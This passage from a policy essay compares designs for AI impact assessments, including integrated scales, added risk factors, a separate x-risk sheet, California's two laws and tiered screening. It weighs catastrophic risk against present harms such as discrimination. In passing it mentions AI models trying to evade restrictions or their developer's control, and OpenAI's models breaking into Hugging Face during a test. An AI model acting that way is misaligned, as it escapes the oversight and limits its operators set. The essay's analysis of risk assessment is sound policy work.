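An assessor who has to describe the worst an AI system could do also has no natural limit and can keep adding assumptions, just as the Corps could have added a hurricane. AI forms could screen catastrophic risks by requiring credible evidence, as US regulators did in 1986.

Litigation puts much less pressure on AI impact assessments. Rosenbaum (1985) explains in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule* that opponents of a project often sued over its impact statement when their real aim was to stop the project. Agencies therefore had reason to write at length about any danger a judge might ask about. Microsoft's template is an internal document, and deployers send their Article 27 assessments to a regulator, so assessors are under less pressure to write for a judge. The Council blamed lawsuits for much of the wasted effort, so its experience is weaker evidence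 about AI assessments. That experience would become more relevant if courts began to stop AI projects over inadequate assessments.

Federal agencies also had to circulate a draft for public comment and respond to serious opposing views, which is how the game department's estimate of a 50% loss got into the ski resort's impact statement beside the Forest Service's 15%. By contrast, Canada publishes its AI assessments only once they are complete, so outsiders have less chance to point out a missing danger or a thin answer about discrimination.

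The use of scientific models carries over only partly to AI. The Corps had records of past spills, a model of a spill's first 24 hours, and knowledge of the tides. AI developers can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon or tries to get around its restrictions, but they have no comparable way to estimate from those results how many people would be harmed. A strict reading of "generally accepted" methods could therefore exclude loss of control from an AI form. Under the Fifth Circuit's more lenient approach, an assessor could extrapolate from test results and known incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

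## Integrated and tiered assessments

When US environmental regulators replaced the worst-case rule in 1986, they kept unlikely catastrophes in impact statements but asked for credible evidence. Designers of AI assessments have instead put every harm on one scale, added catastrophic-risk factors to an existing form, or written a separate sheet or law for catastrophes. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these designs dilutes attention to present harms. The documents describe assessors' tasks without showing how well assessors carry them out.

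### One scale for every right

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wanted a method for assessing AI systems, and the Alan Turing Institute sent it a proposal in September 2021. The proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), made "catastrophic" the highest of four levels of gravity and applied the same levels to every right.

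A team starts with a preliminary analysis:

1. It summarises the project, the people the system could affect and the rights at stake.
2. It answers 71 questions about risk factors, such as whether the system will affect vulnerable groups. Some answers flag a moderate, major or prohibitive risk factor.
3. It rates the likelihood of 40 possible harms, from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely", or 0 if a harm does not apply.
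4. The template calculates a risk number for each harm and lists what the team should look at in the full impact assessment.

The risk number is a sum:

risk number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 to 4 and describes the worst form the harm could take. The number of people affected is also a score on a short scale, not a head count. The proposal's sample report includes these three harms:

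| Harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Risk number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of life or of physical or psychological integrity | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Humiliation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Low |

Leslie and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them because each step up a scale represents multiplication by roughly the same factor, as in the corrected risk grid described earlier. Discrimination ranks below loss of life here, but it would also score 7 if the assessor rated it "likely" instead of "possible". A well-documented harm can therefore score as high as a graver but less likely one.

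Each harm has its own row, so a high risk score in one row does not change the others. Harms that do not apply are left out of the results table. A benefits office could answer "not applicable" to a dozen questions about weapons without lowering its score for discrimination, and the reviewer would not see those answers in the table. This addresses two problems described earlier, the falling percentage score and the reviewer who averages serious and trivial information.

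The proposal distinguishes less clearly between catastrophes. Its highest level of gravity covers one person's death, irreversible injury, the loss of liberty, catastrophic harm to democratic society and harm to the biosphere. Only the score for the number of people affected separates a fatal accident from a disaster that kills millions. On the other hand, the proposal does not put harm to whole societies on a level above the worst violations of one person's rights, as Canada would by adding a fifth level to its form.

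The 71 questions and 40 possible harms add up to slightly more than the 106 questions on Canada's form. Catastrophe is covered by a severity level, which adds nothing to that count, so considering it takes the assessor little extra time. But the questions deliberately focus on a system's context rather than its technical details, which suits a hiring tool better than a model that is dangerous because it can design a pathogen.

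### What the Council of Europe kept

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a much looser method, the *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). It adopted supporting questions and examples a year later, according to the Council's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). Governments and companies may use all, part or none of the method.

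The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), omits the four gravity levels and the formula. Assessors consider how serious each harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is. Public authorities or project teams decide how to combine the answers. They could keep a separate row for each harm, or average everything and bring back the dilution the original proposal avoided.

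The method still covers some large-scale harms. Assessors consider whether a system could do wider damage in combination with others that serve similar purposes, and whether replacing a critical system could disrupt essential services such as electricity. They can also give extra weight to wide and lasting effects on democracy. The same method can be used to assess biased tools. One of its examples is a recruitment tool for the civil service, which is not safety-critical but could still harm vulnerable applicants.

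A screening step lets teams skip the full assessment for low-risk systems. According to the Council of Europe, a team may be able to stop after screening if the harms it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". But catastrophes are usually unlikely, so a team could use this wording to leave out a tail risk. The word "likely" in Article 27 creates the same problem for supporters of catastrophic-risk questions. The word "insignificant" is more likely to exclude present harms, because a small loss for each of many people can look insignificant to whoever fills in the form.

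The method may have little effect on politics because it is voluntary. It does not weaken a legal duty such as the one in Article 27, but a government short of money could ignore the method's questions about both rights and larger dangers.

### Extra factors in an existing form

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. While NIST was drafting it, four researchers at UC Berkeley wrote guidance on catastrophic risk for the agency to use. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) added to an existing process instead of creating a new form.

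A team following the guidance first lists the system's intended uses, other uses people might find for it, and ways to misuse it. It then lists possible harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society, and rates each from "very low" to "very high". The scale comes almost word for word from an older NIST guide to information security. To the "high" level the researchers added several factors that could lead to a catastrophe for society:

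- the same failure across several essential services
- harms that accumulate across society, such as the same bias affecting a large part of the population
- many dangerous uses beyond the intended one, as with a general-purpose model
- badly chosen goals, such as maximising clicks when the real aim is to inform people

Bias is one of the factors that can make a system's potential impact catastrophic. Barrett and colleagues argue that many small harms can add up to a large one, and that catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most. Reviewers would look for discrimination and catastrophic risks in the same place, which should make it harder for one to displace the other.

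An isolated rights violation rates lower on the scale. In its examples, harm to individuals is "high" when it involves death or life-threatening injury, and significant harm short of that is "moderate". Losing a job to biased software would probably be rated moderate, unless the bias was widespread enough to trigger the added factor. One death and a thousand deaths can both be rated "high". A reader who sees only the rating would learn little about either case.

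The guidance partly makes up for this with a section of human rights questions, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that cover discrimination, privacy, personal security, expression, peaceful assembly, work and living standards. Under the guidance, teams should also give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. The people who look for misuse include policy and ethics staff as well as security specialists, which addresses critics' worry that catastrophic-risk questions turn assessment into a job for engineers.

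The full guidance takes time to follow, and the researchers intended it for organisations that already planned a substantial assessment or had a potentially high-risk system. Others could turn it into a few screening questions. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had asked NIST for a similar screen, but its sample question was about physical or psychological injury and human rights. That question would flag a biased hiring tool but might miss a model that could help with a cyberattack if the assessor thought only about the model's ordinary users.

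Barrett and colleagues also suggested sorting systems into three groups: a few large general-purpose models, many narrow applications built on those models, and many small systems with one purpose. They wanted the framework to have a supplement for the general-purpose models, which would leave developers of small systems with almost no extra work. They thought most systems would be easy to sort, but did not report testing this.

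### What NIST adopted

Barrett and colleagues found that the first version of NIST's framework encouraged users to think about risks to society, but discussed catastrophic risk mainly as a challenge and gave little detailed guidance on it. The framework does state that where catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop work until they can manage them, but each team has to work out for itself whether such risks are present.

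In July 2024 NIST published a supplement on generative AI. Its single list of 12 risks includes harmful bias, loss of privacy, and help with making chemical and biological weapons. The supplement resembles the one the Berkeley researchers wanted, though NIST may not have taken the idea from them. Like the framework, it is voluntary, so a company can follow the advice on weapons and skip the advice on bias, or the reverse.

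*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single document can meet several sets of requirements. The researchers worked with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts on a template that covers the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and an international standard for managing AI. Eight practitioners and five experts then compared a completed report with one based on typical existing assessments. They found the new report more complete and broader in its account of the system's effects.

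The study had only thirteen participants, and the eight practitioners among them worked for the company where the researchers had tested the template. They considered a meeting assistant, which gave them little reason to think about mass casualties. The result supports merging forms that cover the same facts about a system, since the team can then describe it once. The researchers did not measure whether answers about discrimination got worse as the document grew.

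### A separate sheet for existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a 15-question sheet for authors of AI safety papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which they define as a risk that could permanently limit humanity's long-term potential. An author completes the sheet in three parts:

1. Eight questions cover how the research might make advanced AI safer. One asks for a future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life.
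2. Six questions cover whether the research also makes AI more capable, and how it might bring existential risks closer.
3. The last question leaves room for doubts and clarifications.

Seven of the questions need written answers and the other eight are tick boxes. None covers discrimination or other violations of rights, and there is no total score. A researcher could therefore complete the sheet alongside an ordinary ethics statement without changing any of the statement's ratings. They would still have to divide their time between the two documents in the days before a deadline.

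The sheet would need rewriting before a company could use it in an impact assessment. Its first question is how the work is "intended to reduce" existential risk, because it was written for researchers who believe their work makes AI safer. Questions for an assessor need to cover the harm a system could do, whatever its makers intend.

Several papers have included completed sheets, and their quality varies. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022)

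One paper describes models trained to predict world events. Its sheet argues that better forecasts could help political leaders make better decisions, which could lower the risk of conflict and, in turn, slow the spread of AI weapons. Each step is possible, but a reviewer would struggle to check any of them.

Other authors were more willing to describe a danger. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training AI on the judgements of people with different expertise, acknowledges in its sheet that progress in this area could hasten existential risk and let more people train advanced systems for harmful purposes. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal activity, the authors worried that their method might make people less concerned about deceptive AI and so encourage a race. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says more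 vaguely that it would speed up AI only in the way any good model of society might.

These examples are weak evidence that the sheet was widely adopted. Hendrycks co-wrote two of the four papers, and a 2022 NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. The prizes gave researchers a reason to write about the subject whether or not the exercise changed their research.

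An early critic, who had spent about two years working on AI forecasting, compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. The critic singled out the forecasting paper and argued that researchers could find some abstract way to claim that almost any AI paper reduced existential risk. Frequent use of the sheet, the critic argued, would pressure researchers to write about safety even when they had nothing to say.

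Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders and colleagues, and that a sheet at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. The forecasting paper supports both sides, because the critic could attack its reasoning only after it was published. Even this defender wanted some screening, and preferred to limit sheets to papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought safety funding, rather than include one in every conference paper.

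### Two laws in one state

California has separate rules for catastrophic risk and for many of the harms that critics care about. Both sets took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. This threshold is much lower than the Delphi study's million deaths. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

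The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as hiring decisions. They can consider harms such as unlawful discrimination. Businesses that already used such technology have until 31 December 2027 to complete their assessments, two years after the frontier law took effect. The EU has a similar gap in time between its duties on systemic risk and Article 27.

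California's frontier law therefore never requires an employer to answer a question about bioweapons, and an AI developer's weapons tests cannot lower an employer's score for discrimination. The two sets of paperwork also go to different agencies. Of the four designs, this one best protects the assessor's time and the weight given to present harms.

Separate rules can still leave gaps between them. If employers share a hiring model, their individual assessments would not reveal a shared fault, as with the 200 hospitals that shared a model. If five employers each wrongly reject 1 in 10 qualified applicants, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 1 in 100,000 when their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 10 when they share a model that always makes the same mistakes. The frontier law would not cover this either, because thousands of unfair rejections are not a single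 incident of the kind it describes.

The privacy rules have their own threshold, defining automated decision-making as technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. A company whose recruiters properly review the software's recommendations may therefore fall outside that part of the rules, though other parts could still apply. It is harder to say whether a recruiter who has to read 400 applications in a morning is reviewing the recommendations properly.

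Unequal funding is the other danger. If the legislature gave the catastrophic-risk agency 20 specialists and the agency reviewing employers' assessments only two, those assessments might get little scrutiny even if the law kept catastrophic-risk questions out of them. The EU's two separate processes carry the same danger. But separate agencies have separate budgets, so campaigners can see an imbalance. In a single office, managers can move a reviewer from discrimination work to weapons work without anyone outside noticing.

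Passing two laws also requires a political majority for each. California adopted both sets of rules, so work on catastrophic risk did not prevent work on privacy there. The privacy rules might still have been stronger without the work on catastrophic risk.

### Screening two systems

A tiered assessment puts the choice of questions inside one form. Suppose every team completes the part on rights, and three invented questions decide who also completes a part on catastrophic risk:

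- **Model:** Does your organisation develop a general-purpose model, or has it changed what one can do?
- **Danger:** Could the system give someone substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, or act in harmful ways that its operators cannot stop?
- **Shared failure:** Could one fault disrupt an essential service, or affect many organisations at the same time?

The table shows possible answers for an employer that buys software to sort job applications and for a company developing a frontier model, one of the most advanced AI models.

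| | Hiring screener | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The employer | The developer |
| Model | No, the employer bought a finished product | Yes |
| Danger | No, the software can only score applications | Unknown before testing, so the answer counts as "yes" |
| Shared failure | The employer asks the vendor how many others use it | Yes, many products depend on the model |
| Rights part | Error rates for different groups, notice to applicants, human review and appeals | Bias and privacy problems in the model that would carry over to other products |
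| Catastrophic-risk part | None for the employer, but the vendor may have to explain how it would find and correct a shared fault | Tests for dangerous abilities, security, limits on what the model can reach, and who can shut it down |

The question about the model follows the way the Berkeley researchers sort systems, and leaves most of the work to the developer. The question about shared failure was written with catastrophes in mind, but it could also draw attention to a form of discrimination that the employer's rights assessment would miss. If the vendor supplies 300 employers, one biased update could shut the same applicants out of all of them.

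The developer still has to complete the rights part. But the dispute over the EU code showed that developers and deployers can each fix problems the other can't, so giving both the same questions would waste some of each team's time.

Invented figures can show how much time tiering might save. Suppose 1,000 teams spend five minutes each on the screen, and ten of them go on to spend 40 hours each on catastrophic risk. The total is about 483 hours. If all 1,000 teams instead had to complete an integrated form, the ten would still spend 40 hours each, and the 990 teams with ordinary systems might spend half an hour each explaining why the extra questions did not apply. The total would then be 895 hours. Tiering would save the teams with ordinary systems about 412 hours.

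The time saving depends on the right ten teams answering "yes". A team that expects 40 hours of extra work has reason to answer "no", particularly if nobody checks. Canada's rule that an unknown answer gets the lowest score would make this worse. Treating "I don't know" as "yes" is safer, but 100 unsure teams would then spend 4,000 hours on the longer part, and the saving would disappear. A short call with a specialist could settle many of these cases first.

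A screen that developers complete only before a public release can come too late, as it would have when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A screen can also become outdated if a system changes. If an employer later let its hiring software send emails, search the internet and reject applicants by itself, the old answer to the question about danger would no longer be reliable. Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewing an assessment at important stages and at least once a year. A screen would need the same reviews, plus another whenever the system gains a major new ability.

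Reviewers could estimate how many systems a screen misses by choosing some "no" answers at random and assessing those systems in full. If they checked 50 systems and found no mistakes, the share of missed systems could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Random checks are therefore good at finding a screen that fails often, but not one that misses a single very dangerous model. Regulators could require all developers of the largest models to complete the catastrophic-risk part, whatever their screening answers.

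### Separate scores and the highest score

Tiering alone does not keep added questions from diluting a system's score. On Canada's form, as in the earlier example, extra questions answered "no" can lower a system's percentage and move it from Level III to Level II.

Separate scores prevent this. In that example, the system has 95 of 169 points on the existing questions and none of the 21 points for catastrophic risk. Its catastrophic-risk score is 0%, but its rights score stays at 56%, or Level III, so the department must still meet every Level III requirement.

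If the government wants a single level, it can use the higher of the two:

overall level = max(rights level, catastrophic-risk level)

The result can never be below the rights level. For the system in the example, max(III, I) is III, so adding the new questions does not change its level. An average lacks this protection because any low score lowers it.

The highest-score rule has a different weakness. A frontier model might be at Level IV for catastrophic risk and Level I for rights. If its treatment of job applicants became much worse and its rights level rose to III, its overall level would still be IV, and a reader who saw only that level would not know that anything had changed. The developer would also have less reason to fix the bias, since doing so would not lower the overall level.

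The form could avoid this by publishing both levels and attaching requirements to each. A Level III for rights would require human review and a way to appeal, and a Level IV for catastrophic risk would require tests by outside specialists. The developer could not use good work on one to excuse poor work on the other. A minister or company director could still use the higher level to decide which system to worry about most.

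Taking the highest score also makes the overall result sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a form has ten categories of risk, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly rating each one as very high. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Many harmless systems would end up at the top level, and reviewers might stop taking that level seriously. Using two broad scores instead of ten would reduce the chance to just under 10%. Reviewers could also ask for evidence before accepting a very high rating, much as the 1986 environmental rule required credible evidence of a catastrophe.

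Whatever the scoring rule, a reviewer who sees "Level IV: catastrophic risk" above "Level III: rights" may spend all their time on the catastrophic-risk part. Giving each part its own reviewer would help, as would requiring sign-off on both parts before the system goes ahead. An organisation with only one reviewer could at least reserve time for the rights part before that person starts on catastrophic risk.

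### How the designs compare

The table shows where each design is likely to protect attention to present harms and where it could fail to do so. The entries are inferences from how the designs work. The last row combines the three screening questions with separate scores, and an organisation could add both to any of the first three designs.

| Design | Assessor's time | Weight of present harms | Reviewer's scrutiny | Political agenda | Main cost |
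|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for every right (Leslie and colleagues) | Little extra work, though the form is long | Protected by a separate row for each harm | Harms that do not apply leave the results table, but the highest scores may get most attention | Voluntary, so it does not replace legal duties | Puts one death and the collapse of a democracy at the same level of gravity |
| Added factors (Barrett and colleagues) | Heavy for a full assessment, light if a screen comes first | Widespread bias can count as catastrophic, but an isolated rights harm may rate only "moderate" | One team looks at both kinds of harm | Voluntary, and users can pick the parts they like | A single rating can hide harm to individuals |
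| Separate sheet (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Extra work for the same author | Unaffected, as the sheet has no score | Depends on whether anyone challenges the answers | Little effect while use is limited to research | Has no questions about rights and invites vague claims |
| Separate laws (California) | Employers avoid questions meant for frontier developers | Unaffected, as the assessments are separate | Each agency reviews its own subject | Needs support for two sets of rules | Unequal funding, and harms that fall between the rules |
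| Tiered form with separate scores | Little extra work for most teams | Protected if the form publishes both scores | Best with a reviewer for each part | One form needs support from both camps | The screen can miss a dangerous system |
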